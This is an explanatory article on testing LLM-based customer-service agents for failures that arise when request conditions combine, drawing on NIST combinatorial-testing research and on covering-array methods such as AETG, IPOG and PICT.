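Training data may contain many examples of each condition but very few of the combination. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) states that individual skills are abundant in training text, but combinations follow a long-tailed distribution, in which a few are common and most are rare. A model may therefore have seen many discounts and many currency conversions but few refunds that require both.

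To test whether examples of combined skills help, Wei and colleagues trained models on 4,000 single-skill examples, with or without 500 examples that each combined several skills. Adding examples that combined two skills raised the score on a set of complex instructions from −22.75 to 23.91, on a scale where GPT-4o scored 59.3. Because the gain is so large, the quality of the added examples may explain part of it. Training one version of Llama-3-8B on 4,000 examples that combined related skills raised its score from 34.2 to 36.3, while training it on the same number of examples that combined random skills lowered its score to 30.8.

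Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test with agents in *CompoWorld*. They built 448 simulated services, such as email, calendars and databases, and generated tasks that require using information from one service in another. They trained one copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 1,000 examples that each used a single service, and another copy on 1,000 examples that combined services.

| Success rate | Before training | Single services | Combined services |
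|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business tasks across several applications) | 10.3% | 12.8% | 33.3% |
| τ³-Banking (customer support for a bank) | 10.7% | 9.6% | 17.5% |

More practice with single services helped little or not at all, while the same number of combined examples helped considerably. This is good evidence that agents can learn to combine services, but don't learn it well from practice with single services. However, the combined tasks were also longer and more varied, and Yang and colleagues credit the gain partly to this complexity and diversity. The model may have learned to carry out long tasks in general.

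### Separating combinations from length

The same problem affects much of the evidence on combinations. A request with more conditions is usually longer, requires more actions and gives the agent more opportunities to lose track. Length alone can cause failures. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks, but fewer than 10% when the same tasks followed a long history of other interactions.

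Barres and colleagues combined two to nine small faults in each of the 114 telephone-support tasks they kept for τ²-Bench. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini succeeded less often as the number of faults rose, and almost never on tasks that needed more than seven actions. But tasks with more faults also needed more actions, and all ten tasks with eight or nine faults concerned picture messages. Picture-message problems required six actions on average, compared with 2.3 for a simple loss of service. The decline could therefore come from the combination of faults, the number of actions or the type of problem.

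Conversation also made the tasks harder, because the customer had to carry out some steps on the phone. When the agent controlled the phone itself, success rose by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. Giving the agents the complete list of required actions also helped, especially o4-mini. Some failures therefore came from trouble working out what to do, and others from trouble guiding the customer. Success fell as the number of actions grew, even without a customer.

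Meyer and colleagues' voice agents completed 65.8% of simple calls and 52.2% of complex ones. All 11 agents did worse on the complex calls, by margins ranging from less than one point to almost 28. But a call counted as complex if it required several dependent actions, involved more than one card, included a change to the database during the call, or had a complicated identity check. The 13.6-point difference cannot show which of these features affected completion, or whether any of them interacted.

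The independence baseline corrects for part of this problem. If an extra condition adds a step with a 5% chance of error, the multiplication already includes that chance. But the baseline doesn't correct for a longer request making every step harder. The same limitation applies to CompWoB+, where a page with eight components has more text and a longer list of instructions than a page with three.

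Experiments that control for length suggest that accuracy also depends on how many things a model must track. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini meaningless text and rules for replacing certain words with others. He varied the number of rules, the length of the text and the share of words to replace so that he could estimate each effect separately. The model could apply about 37 rules with 95% accuracy, but only about half as many rules at that accuracy when every word needed replacing. His review also describes an experiment by Wang and Sun in which models read a stream of updates and reported the latest value of each item. With the stream's length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to less than 5% with 46.

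These results show the effect of having more to track, but not whether particular conditions interfere with each other. Harada and colleagues could predict a model's success from the number of instructions alone, with an error of about 10%, even for combinations that weren't in the data used to make the prediction. That suggests the number of instructions matters more than the mix. But they had deliberately excluded instructions that conflict or are hard to combine, which are the ones most likely to interact. Tests in which each replacement rule applies to a separate word can't reveal such effects either.

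A store could test the two explanations by comparing two conversations. In one, a customer returns three items: one from a split order, one bought in dollars and one bought during a promotion that has since expired. In the other, the customer returns a single item to which all three conditions apply. The first conversation includes the same conditions and is probably longer, so if the agent handles it well but fails the second, length is unlikely to be the cause.

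### Stronger models and the remaining gap

Some of the steepest declines have largely disappeared in newer models. In early 2025, the best of the four models that Barres and colleagues tested solved 49% of the telephone-support tasks. That August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 96.7%. Even if all of GPT-5's failures were among the ten tasks with eight or nine faults, it solved about six of those ten.

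Training on combinations can also make up for a model's small size. After training on 3,000 examples and 1,000 practice tasks, Yang and colleagues' model completed 32.3% of AutomationBench tasks, compared with 28.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27.7% for GPT-5.4 and 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Those three are much stronger general models, although newer versions have since replaced them. However, all three beat the trained model on τ³-Banking.

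Meeting every requirement remains much harder than meeting most of them. On AutomationBench, GPT-5.4 earned about 68% of the available partial credit but completed only 27.7% of the tasks. The trained model earned 73% and completed 32.3%. A refund in the right currency but with the wrong discount is still the wrong amount, so a store should judge its agent by the share of tasks it completes.

A better overall score also doesn't mean that conditions interact less. A stronger model makes fewer errors on single conditions, so its baseline is higher too. On CompWoB+ tasks with eight components, GPT-4o-mini succeeded more than twice as often as Qwen3-8B, but both fell 46 points short of the independent prediction. In Eliav's test with 40 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them more often than Qwen 27B, but it fell 53 points below its baseline, while Qwen fell about three points below its own.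 A store that switches to a better model therefore needs to remeasure both the single conditions and their combinations.

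## How many conditions it takes to trigger a failure

Testing every pair or triple of values takes far fewer tests than testing every complete request, but it makes sense only if failures usually depend on two or three conditions. If a wrong refund could require particular values of all twelve conditions, a store would again need 16.8 million tests. Researchers at NIST have counted the conditions needed to trigger failures in ordinary software and found that the number is usually small.

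### What the failure reports show

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the time is set to 20 minutes. That failure needs two conditions, whereas a failure at 20 minutes on any power setting would need only one.

The researchers counted conditions by reading failure reports, including 15 years of medical device recalls. One ventilator could fail under two conditions, when its altitude adjustment was 0 metres and its flow volume was below 2.2 litres per minute. The failure in the most complex recall needed four. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes them: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged.

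Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, did the same with 194 bug reports for the Mozilla browser and 171 for the Apache web server. One browser window stayed blank until the user entered a search term. Kuhn and Reilly counted this failure as needing one condition, because opening the window was enough to cause it. The NASA figures come from 329 error reports that engineers filed while developing and testing a system for storing scientific data.

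The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues combines these results with figures for network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance program. The table gives the share of failures triggered by at most the stated number of conditions.

| System | 1 condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
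| Browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53% | 74% | 89% | 100% | 100% |

Most failures need one or two conditions, progressively fewer need three or more, and the maximum is small. Kuhn calls this pattern the *interaction rule* in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*. None of the ten datasets in Kuhn's *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing* (2016) included a failure that needed more than six conditions. Nobody has found one since, according to NIST's web page *Combinatorial testing*, updated in June 2025.

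The systems differ a good deal below that maximum, however. Testing every pair of conditions would catch 97% of the failures in the medical devices but only 53% of those in the collision-avoidance program. Testing every triple would narrow the range to between 74% and 99%. The number of conditions also depends on the type of failure. Of 3,045 reported flaws that let an attacker make a system unavailable, 93% needed a single condition and none needed more than three.

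### Why testing small combinations could be enough

Suppose every failure needs at most t conditions. Any request that fails then contains a combination of t or fewer values that causes the failure regardless of the other values. If a team's tests include every t-way combination, at least one test contains that combination and also fails. So if every test passes, no request can fail, including the millions the team never tried.

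For example, the store's four conditions have 54 pairs of values. The agent that converts the price and the discount at different exchange rates fails on the four pairs that combine dollars or yen with a running or expired promotion. Tests that cover all 54 pairs must include these four, so the team does not need to try each one with every shipment and payment method.

NIST calls such testing "pseudo-exhaustive" or "effectively exhaustive". The logic is sound, but it depends on several premises that may not hold.

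The most obvious requirement is that t, the largest number of conditions tested together, is high enough. Nobody can know in advance how many conditions it takes to trigger a system's worst failure, so Kuhn and colleagues suggest in their NASA paper relying on the history of similar systems. For instance, if a type of software has never had a failure that took more than four conditions to trigger, a team could test every combination of up to five.

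It is also easy to count too few conditions. Suppose the agent correctly refuses to refund a parcel that is still in transit. It then never reaches the faulty currency conversion, so the parcel's arrival is a third condition for the failure. If the only test with dollars and an expired promotion also has a parcel in transit, the agent passes and the fault goes undetected. A failure report could easily leave out the third condition because delivered parcels are ordinary.

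The right conditions and values must be in the *input model*, the list of conditions, values and forbidden combinations from which testers generate their tests. In the recall where the failure needed four conditions, testing every combination of dose, pump setting and battery charge would have missed it if nobody had listed the number of days elapsed. The ventilator's flow volume can vary continuously, so a tester has to pick a few values to represent the rest. A tester who picked 3, 5 and 10 litres per minute could try all of them at every altitude without triggering a failure that occurs only below 2.2.

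The argument also assumes that the result does not depend on a complex sequence of events, and that somebody recognises a failure when it occurs. A crash is easy to recognise, but a wrong refund may not be. If the agent refunds $44.00 when the store's rule gives $35.20, the tester has to know the correct amount to notice the error. In an earlier article, Kuhn and colleagues call this the most glaring of the practical problems, because running a thousand tests is of little use without knowing the correct result of each.

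### Branches in the program

Failures may need few conditions because a program's next step seldom depends on many conditions at once. Programs test conditions at *branches*, such as "if the order is in dollars, convert the price". Kuhn illustrates the ventilator failure with one branch inside another. The program checks whether the altitude adjustment is 0 and, if so, whether the volume is below 2.2. The faulty code runs only if both are true.

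The 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues tests this explanation by counting the variables in 7,685 branch statements from five airborne systems. About 74% of the statements depended on one variable, 20% on two and 4.5% on three. Only 19 statements, about 1 in 400, depended on more than six variables, although one of these depended on 19.

These figures are close to those for the NASA database, where 68% of failures needed one condition and 93% needed at most two. Failures in the other systems mostly needed more conditions than the branches did. Nesting could explain some of the difference. In the ventilator example, each of the two branches depends on one variable, but the program reaches the fault only when both conditions hold.

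Another reason, Kuhn and colleagues suggest, is that testing and use expose the simplest failures first. The NASA reports came from development, when many simple faults remained. By contrast, hundreds of millions of people had used the network software, and only 17% of its failures needed a single condition. The medical devices were also finished products, yet 97% of their failures needed at most two conditions. But Kuhn puts their users in the hundreds, so their faults had much less chance to show up. The systems also differed in size and purpose, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of use.

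If this explanation is right, testing pairs of conditions will become less useful to a store as its agent matures. The team will fix the failures that need one or two conditions, so a growing share of the remaining failures will need three or more.

### Doubts about pairwise testing and failure reports

Many testers adopted pairwise testing before anyone had counted how many failures it would miss. In *Pairwise Testing: A Best Practice That Isn't*, Bach and Schroeder (2006) objected to the hype around the technique and wanted testers to treat it as one among many. They did not object to combining conditions, which Bach calls one of his favourite things in testing.

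A tester who writes on the website DevelopSense describes their paper as "an earthquake". About a year earlier, the tester had been planning tests for a product due for release, and later concluded that the plan would have revealed nothing about what mattered to the project and that the time would have been better spent using the product and watching what it did. The company released the product months late and then had to withdraw it for about six months.

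NIST's researchers agree that testing pairs is not enough, and their 2010 guide warns that it may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. In one of Kuhn's examples, a network simulator had 31 million possible configurations, and some of them caused a deadlock, in which traffic stops permanently. Tests of every pair of settings found no deadlocks, tests of every triple found two or three, and tests of every 4-way combination found 14. But testing larger combinations answers only part of the criticism, because it does not help a team that has chosen the wrong conditions or would learn more by trying the product.

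The failure reports may also be biased. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls had enough detail to count the conditions. The other 233 could include more complicated failures, since a manufacturer that does not know exactly what triggers a failure will struggle to describe it.

Kuhn and Reilly list several reasons their counts could be too low or too high. Users and developers may have found mainly the easy bugs, which would make failures look simpler than they are. One function can also set several conditions at once, so a report that names only the function would give too low a count. On the other hand, many server reports listed every setting in use, including some that may have been irrelevant. This could explain why no server failure needed five conditions but 3.6% apparently needed six.

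The absence of reported failures with seven conditions is weak evidence that such faults do not exist. If a failure needed seven independent values that each appeared in 5% of requests, it would occur once in 1.28 billion requests, so a few thousand reports would be very unlikely to include it. Such reports can show that complicated failures are a small share of those people notice and report, but the pseudo-exhaustive argument needs a stronger claim.

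### Systems tested in every configuration

A better check is to test every possible combination. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) did this in *Test them all, is it worth it?* for JHipster, a web application generator whose constraints allow 26,256 configurations. They spent eight person-months building the test system, then ran all the configurations over four nights using 80 machines.

About 36% of the configurations failed, almost all because of six faults. Five of the faults occurred only when two particular options were combined, and the sixth required four. For example, every application that combined the MongoDB database with social login failed to compile, because the generator left out a line of code that this pair requires. The 12 configurations that JHipster's developers tested had revealed none of the six faults.

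Halin and colleagues then checked how many faults a smaller set of tests would have found. A set of 41 configurations that covered every pair of options found the five faults that needed two options. A set of 126 that covered every triple found all six, although covering every triple does not guarantee including the four-option combination that causes the sixth. A failure that needs four conditions is not always rare. This combination occurs in 5.6% of JHipster's configurations, so 126 configurations drawn at random would contain about seven examples.

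The search for causes covered combinations of at most four options, so it could not have identified a fault that needed five or more. But Halin and colleagues also examined the logs of the 242 failures that the six faults did not explain and traced them to the test system and its network, so they are unlikely to have missed such a fault.

Kuhn reports a similar check of how browsers handle events such as clicks and key presses. NIST already had 36,626 tests that covered every combination of the chosen values, so the researchers could compare the results of smaller test sets with those of the full set.

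| Combinations covered | Tests | Failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 702 | 27 |
| Every triple | 1,342 | 27 |
| Every 4-way combination | 1,818 | 72 |
| Every 5-way combination | 2,742 | 72 |
| Every 6-way combination | 4,227 | 72 |

The 4-way tests found all 72 failures with about 5% of the original tests, which supports the claim that testing combinations of a few conditions is enough. But the results do not fit the other half of the interaction rule, that progressively fewer failures need more conditions. Tests covering triples found no failures that pairs had missed, but 4-way tests found 45 more. Some of these may share a cause, since several mouse events have the same settings. Still, a team that increased t until it stopped finding new failures would have stopped at three and missed these 45.

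Both studies avoid the bias in failure reports. They tested every combination of the conditions and values in their models, but not conditions or values that people had left out. The JHipster failures were also easy to recognise, because the application did not compile or build. A configuration that built successfully but calculated the wrong refund could have passed.

### Whether the rule holds for agents

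None of NIST's counts covers an agent built on a language model. The closest system in its papers is the Remote Agent, an expert system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help. According to the NASA paper by Kuhn and colleagues, testing every pair of inputs detected more than 80% of the faults that led to incorrect plans or kept the system from finding a plan, but only about half of the faults in the planner's engine and interfaces. These figures are a poor guide to a language model because the Remote Agent followed rules that people had written.

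The interaction rule should still apply to part of an agent. Its tools are ordinary programs with branches. If a returns tool checks only an order's status and therefore refunds an undelivered parcel, it has the same sort of fault as the ventilator. Written policies also consist largely of "if" clauses. Most of these probably have only a few conditions, though some, such as the airline's compensation rule, have more.

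A language model produces its answer from all the text it has received, not through a separate branch for each condition, so any part of a request could affect how it handles the rest. An agent may also fail because it has too much to track, as the models in Eliav's experiment may have done, in which case no particular combination of values is responsible. If an agent lost track whenever a request had six unusual values, whatever they were, the failure would need six conditions. If it lost track only at eight, the failure would need more conditions than any in NIST's data.

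Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured how keywords interact inside a language model. They gave models questions with two possible answers. One question asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the group All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue, and the second rules out Clapton, but the model chose Clapton anyway. Tong and colleagues suggest that it linked the record label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

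To measure such effects, they replaced the model's internal representation of a keyword with an average one and recorded how far the model's preference between the two answers moved. They repeated this for every combination of the candidate keywords. If replacing one keyword moves the preference by 2 points and replacing another moves it by 3, replacing both should move it by 5, provided the two don't interact. A change of 8 points would mean that their interaction accounts for the other 3. Any effect left over after accounting for single keywords and pairs must come from three or more keywords together.

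Combinations of three or more keywords accounted for 29.9% of the total interaction strength when the model answered wrongly and 28.5% when it answered correctly, with pairs accounting for the rest. These larger combinations were therefore common, but they barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The difference was clearer for keyword pairs that pulled towards opposite answers, which made up 19.3% of pairs when the model was wrong and 13.7% when it was right.

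The 30% figure resembles the results for ordinary software. Of the failures in NIST's data that needed more than one condition, between about 9% (for the medical devices) and about half (for the server) needed at least three. But NIST counted failures, while Tong and colleagues measured changes in preference. Many small interactions among three keywords could add up to 30% of the total without changing any answer. The questions in their study also involved no policy, tools or conversation. The result is good evidence that a model's choices can depend on combinations larger than pairs, but it doesn't show how many conditions a store should combine in its tests.

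The store also cannot choose t from the history of similar systems, as NIST recommends, until somebody has counted the conditions behind a large number of agent failures. An agent that has too much to track may be easy to catch but hard to diagnose. Every test of the store's larger model sets all twelve conditions. If each condition has one ordinary value and three unusual ones, and the tests use them equally often, a test contains nine unusual values on average. An agent that loses track when six values are unusual would fail nearly all of these tests, and the team could not tell from the results whether any pair or triple also causes a failure.

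## How covering arrays fit the combinations into few tests

Each test covers several pairs of values, because a return request has a value for every condition. A team can therefore test every pair with fewer tests than there are pairs. A *covering array* is a table with one row per test and one column per condition, in which every combination of a chosen size appears in at least one row.

In the standard notation, a covering array CA(N; t, k, v) has N rows and k columns, and every entry is one of v values. For any t columns, each of the vᵗ combinations of their values must appear in at least one row. The number t is the array's *strength*, so pairwise testing uses strength 2. Colbourn presents the covering array as a looser form of the *orthogonal array*, which is used to design experiments and must contain every such combination equally often.

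### Nine tests for 54 pairs

Nine of the store's 81 possible requests are enough to cover every pair.

| Test | Shipment | Currency | Promotion | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One parcel | Euros | None | Card |
| 2 | One parcel | Dollars | Expired | Gift card |
| 3 | One parcel | Yen | Running | Both |
| 4 | Split, all delivered | Euros | Running | Gift card |
| 5 | Split, all delivered | Dollars | None | Both |
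| 6 | Split, all delivered | Yen | Expired | Card |
| 7 | Split, one parcel in transit | Euros | Expired | Both |
| 8 | Split, one parcel in transit | Dollars | Running | Card |
| 9 | Split, one parcel in transit | Yen | None | Gift card |

Four conditions can be paired in six ways, and each pairing has nine combinations of values, for a total of 54. Each test contains six of these combinations, so nine tests can cover all 54 only if none repeats. Dollars, for example, appear in tests 2, 5 and 8, once with each shipment, each promotion and each payment method. Fewer than nine tests would not be enough, because shipment and currency alone have nine combinations and each test can contain only one of them.

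A tester might instead start from an ordinary request and change one condition at a time. Cohen, Dalal and colleagues compared the two approaches in *The AETG System* (1997), using a telephone call with four conditions of three values each. Changing one condition at a time also takes nine tests, but it covers only 30 of the 54 pairs. The 24 missing pairs are those in which both values differ from the starting request. If the store started from a one-parcel order paid in euros by card, with no promotion, it would never test a foreign currency with a promotion, so it would miss the failure in which the agent converts the price and the discount at different rates. The covering array includes that combination in tests 2, 3, 6 and 8.

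### What the nine tests miss

There are four ways to choose three of the conditions, and each choice has 27 combinations of values, so the store has 108 triples. Each test contains four triples, so the nine tests cover 36, a third of the total. One missing triple is a split order with everything delivered, payment in dollars and an expired promotion. Only test 5 has that shipment and currency, and it has no promotion. An equally good table could pair that shipment and currency with any of the three promotion values, so a table chosen without regard to this triple has a one-in-three chance of including it.

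Covering all 108 triples takes 27 tests. Shipment, currency and promotion alone form 27 triples, and each test covers only one of them, so fewer tests cannot be enough. Choosing a suitable payment method for each test covers the remaining triples.

The nine tests are more likely to catch a less specific failure. Suppose the agent fails whenever a split order of either kind, a foreign currency of either kind and an expired promotion occur together. Every nine-row table that covers all pairs will then include a failing test. Such a table has exactly three tests with an expired promotion, and these include each shipment once and each currency once. Only one of the three has a single parcel and only one is in euros, so at least one has both a split order and a foreign currency. In the table above, it is test 6.

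This guarantee depends on the list of values. Suppose the team combined dollars and yen into one value, "foreign", because it expected the agent to treat them alike, and also combined the two kinds of split order. The store would still need nine tests, because promotion and payment form nine pairs. But the three tests with an expired promotion could now be a split order in euros, a single parcel in a foreign currency and a single parcel in euros. The table could cover every pair and still miss the failure. Listing similar values separately can therefore help a pairwise table catch a failure that needs three conditions, and in this case it adds no tests.

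The guarantee can also fail in a longer table. If four tests include an expired promotion, two could combine it with a split order and euros, and the other two with a single parcel and a foreign currency. No test would then combine an expired promotion, a split order and a foreign currency. A team that wants to be sure of testing a triple should specify it or use strength 3.

### How the number of tests grows

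If each condition has v values, an array of strength t needs at least vᵗ tests, because any t conditions have vᵗ combinations of values and each test contains only one of them. With four values per condition, this lower limit is 16 tests for pairs, 64 for triples and 256 for 4-way combinations. It does not depend on the number of conditions.

Cohen and colleagues proved that adding conditions increases the number of tests only slowly. Suppose U pairs are still missing from a table. Each missing pair appears in 1/v² of all possible tests, so an average test contains U/v² of the missing pairs. At least one test must contain that many or more. If the team always adds the best available test, then after r tests the number of missing pairs is at most

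P × (1 − 1/v²)ʳ,

where P is the number of pairs at the start. Once this falls below 1, the table is complete.

The store's larger model, with twelve conditions of four values each, has 1,056 pairs, so 108 tests are enough. Doubling the number of conditions to 24 raises this limit to only 131 tests, while the number of complete requests rises from 16.8 million to 281 trillion. This growth in tests is *logarithmic*, meaning that the number of tests increases with the logarithm of the number of conditions.

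Actual tables are usually much shorter than the limit. In *Input Space Modeling*, Park (2026) calculates that 51 tests are always enough for ten conditions with three values each, but a simple algorithm needs only 16.

In *IPOG*, Lei, Kacker and colleagues give the sizes of the tables their tool generated for two larger models. One has ten conditions with five values each. The other, which models part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, has twelve conditions with two to ten values each.

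| Model | Complete combinations | Tests for all pairs | All triples | All 4-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten conditions, five values each | 9,765,625 | 48 | 308 | 1,843 |
| Collision-avoidance module | 460,800 | 100 | 400 | 1,361 |

The first two figures for the collision-avoidance module are the smallest possible. Two of its conditions have ten values each and another has four, so the first two form 100 pairs and all three form 400 triples.

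Raising the strength from pairs to 4-way combinations would increase the cost of running the ten-condition model once from about $29 to $1,124, at Yao and colleagues' price of $0.61 per conversation. Someone would also have to work out 1,843 expected outcomes instead of 48.

The number of tests also rises steeply as each condition takes more values. For 4-way testing of ten conditions, Lei and colleagues needed 46 tests with two values per condition, 649 with four and 28,985 with ten. By contrast, increasing the number of five-value conditions from ten to 15 raised the total only from 1,843 to 2,497.

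Cohen and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested two releases of a network-monitoring system. The first had 61 conditions and needed 41 tests to cover all pairs. The second had 75 conditions and thousands of times as many complete combinations, but needed only 28 tests, mainly because the number of conditions with four values had fallen from 15 to one. A store can therefore add the customer's membership tier to its model with few extra tests, but it should have a reason for listing ten currencies instead of three.

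### Building the table one test at a time

The proof assumes that the team can find the best test at every step, which would mean comparing 16.8 million requests in the larger model. AETG, a test generator from the telecommunications research company Bellcore, looks for a good test instead:

1. Choose the value that appears in the most missing pairs.
2. Put the other conditions in random order.
3. For each condition in turn, choose the value that forms the most missing pairs with the values already chosen.
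4. Repeat these steps to make 50 candidate tests, and keep the one that covers the most missing pairs.
5. Continue adding tests until no pairs are missing.

Suppose the store's table contains only test 1, with one parcel, euros, no promotion and a card. Each of those four values is still missing six pairs, and every other value is missing nine. The algorithm might therefore start with dollars, one of the values missing nine. If promotion comes next, each of its three values would add one missing pair with dollars, so the algorithm might break the tie by choosing "expired". It might then choose a single parcel, which adds missing pairs with both dollars and "expired". For payment, a gift card would add three missing pairs, but a card would add only two because test 1 already combines a card with a single parcel. The algorithm therefore chooses the gift card, and the completed test 2 covers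 six new pairs.

This is a *greedy* algorithm, meaning it makes the best immediate choice without considering its effect on later ones. Several values often tie, and an unlucky choice among them can lead to a longer table. Cohen and colleagues found that generating 50 complete tables with different random choices and keeping the shortest sometimes reduced the number of tests by 10% to 20%.

### Building it one condition at a time

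Lei and colleagues' IPOG algorithm starts with a table of every combination of a few conditions, then adds the other conditions one by one. To cover pairs, it starts with the first two conditions, such as shipment and currency, which have nine combinations.

To add a third condition, the algorithm first gives each existing row the value that covers the most missing pairs. Lei and colleagues call this *horizontal growth*. If any pairs are still missing, *vertical growth* covers them by adding rows or filling entries that earlier steps left blank. The table below shows both steps for the promotion condition. In a tie, the algorithm takes the first value in the order none, running, expired.

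| Row | Shipment | Currency | Promotion added | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One parcel | Euros | None | 2 |
| 2 | One parcel | Dollars | Running | 2 |
| 3 | One parcel | Yen | Expired | 2 |
| 4 | Split, all delivered | Euros | Running | 2 |
| 5 | Split, all delivered | Dollars | None | 2 |
| 6 | Split, all delivered | Yen | None | 1 |
| 7 | Split, one parcel in transit | Euros | Expired | 2 |
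| 8 | Split, one parcel in transit | Dollars | None | 1 |
| 9 | Split, one parcel in transit | Yen | Running | 2 |
| 10 (new) | Split, all delivered | Dollars | Expired | 2 |

After nine rows, an expired promotion had not yet appeared with dollars or with a fully delivered split order. A tenth row covers both pairs and happens to include the triple that the earlier table missed. In row 5, however, the algorithm chose "none" when "expired" would also have covered two new pairs. If it had chosen "expired", the remaining rows would also have covered two pairs each, and nine rows would have been enough.

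The algorithm then adds payment in the same way. The new row has no payment method yet, so the algorithm can fill that blank to cover another missing pair. For triples, it starts with every combination of the first three conditions and then follows the same steps.

This method suits a model that changes over time. NIST's *Pairwise Testing and Beyond* describes a tool that uses an earlier version of the algorithm and can extend an existing set of tests when someone adds a condition or a value. A store that starts offering payment in instalments could keep its old tests and their expected refunds, and add only the tests needed to cover the new combinations.

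### Why tools rarely find the shortest table

Even the small example has about 260 billion ways to choose nine of its 81 possible requests. Checking whether one choice covers every pair is easy, but checking all 260 billion is impractical, and larger models have far more.

If every condition is an on-off switch and all combinations are possible, N tests can cover every pair for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) conditions, where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Six tests are therefore enough for ten switches, and seven are enough for 15. For other numbers of values and higher strengths, researchers often know only upper and lower limits on the minimum number of tests.

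Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that forbidding some pairs makes even the on-off case *NP-hard*, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. They developed a method that proves a table is as short as possible and tried it on 300 random models with 10 to 50 switches, but it often failed to finish within 30 minutes. A faster method without that guarantee solved more than twice as many models, and its tables were just as short whenever the first method had found the shortest possible one.

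Most teams use a tool that quickly finds a reasonably short table. ACTS, which NIST distributes for free, uses IPOG and related algorithms. *Improving IPOG's Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme* (Kacker, Kuhn and Lei, 2015) shortened the tables for many real systems by covering the missing combinations in a better order.

PICT, a Microsoft tool, reads a text file that lists the conditions, their values and any constraints. It covers pairs unless the user asks for a higher strength. According to a copy of its manual at Nantes Université, changing the random starting point often changes the number of tests by 5% to 10%, so a team can run PICT from several starting points and keep the shortest table.

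A slower search may be worthwhile when each test is expensive. For a model of the Apache web server, Park reports that a greedy algorithm produced 42 tests in 76 seconds, while simulated annealing, which repeatedly alters a table to find a shorter one, produced 32 in 109 seconds. With 33 more seconds of searching, a store would need ten fewer conversations every time it tested its agent. For the GCC compiler, however, simulated annealing saved only three tests and took 32 minutes instead of three and a half.

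### Impossible combinations

If the store never offers promotions on yen orders, tests 3 and 6 in the nine-row table are impossible. Deleting them would lose ten of the 52 valid pairs, because each test contains five that appear nowhere else. Without test 6, for example, the team would never test a card payment with yen, an expired promotion or a fully delivered split order.

The team can recover these pairs by replacing each impossible test with two possible ones.

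| Impossible test | Replacements |
|---|---|
| 3: one parcel, yen, running, both | One parcel, yen, none, both |
| | One parcel, dollars, running, both |
| 6: split and all delivered, yen, expired, card | Split and all delivered, yen, none, card |
| | Split and all delivered, dollars, expired, card |

The constraint leaves fewer possible requests but increases the number of tests from nine to 11, the fewest any table could use. Yen needs three tests, one for each shipment, and none of them can have a promotion. Running and expired promotions need another three tests each. Orders without a promotion must also appear in euros and in dollars, which takes two more.

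The second replacement for test 6 recovers the missing pairs with either euros or dollars, but using dollars also covers the triple that the original table missed.

Constraints can also reduce the number of tests. Serra and colleagues give an example with five switches, where covering every pair takes at least six tests. Forbidding one particular pair leaves the minimum at six, forbidding a second lowers it to five, and forbidding a third raises it back to six. A forbidden pair no longer needs a test, but forbidding it also limits which other pairs can share one. In their random models, one to ten constraints usually raised the minimum, while larger numbers could raise or lower it.

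It is therefore better to apply constraints while generating the table than to delete rows afterwards. AETG can discard any candidate test that breaks a constraint, or avoid choosing the value that would break it. Cohen and colleagues used AETG to test calls to toll-free numbers, where constraints left 336 of 480 combinations possible. AETG covered every valid pair in 30 tests, which saved considerable time because each test took a few hours.

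Orthogonal arrays are much harder to adapt than covering arrays, because removing one pair breaks the requirement that all pairs appear equally often. That requirement also makes them long when there are many conditions. For 100 switches, an orthogonal array needs at least 101 tests, while a covering array needs ten.

Constraints can together rule out combinations that nobody listed. If yen orders never have promotions and the store accepts gift cards only on promotional orders, then no yen order can involve a gift card. A generator must detect this, or it will try to cover an impossible pair. Constraints can also contradict one another so that no test is possible. Serra and colleagues proved that 76 of their 300 models had such contradictions, but ACTS produced a table for every one of them. A team should therefore check the finished tests against its constraints, whichever tool it uses.

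Requests that the agent should refuse belong in the table, but a refusal can hide other faults. If the store refuses returns while a parcel is in transit, tests 7, 8 and 9 never reach a refund calculation. No test would then calculate a refund in dollars during a promotion, because only test 8 combines those two values. AETG avoids this by putting each value that should cause a rejection in a separate test. The store could change the shipment in those three tests to one of the delivered values and add a tenth test for the parcel in transit. This would keep all the other pairs.

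### Required tests and higher strength where it matters

Most generators let a team specify tests that the table must include. Cohen and colleagues call these *seed tests*. They are useful for past complaints, common requests and combinations where a mistake would be especially serious. A seed can be partial. For example, the team could require a fully delivered split order in dollars with an expired promotion and have the tool fill in the payment method.

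A required test does not always make the table longer. If the team swapped dollars and yen throughout the original nine-row table, every pair would still appear once, and test 6 would contain the required triple. However, PICT silently removes any seed that breaks a constraint, according to the documentation of CoverTable, a similar tool. A team that adds a constraint could lose the test for an old complaint without noticing, so it should check that its required tests are still in the final table.

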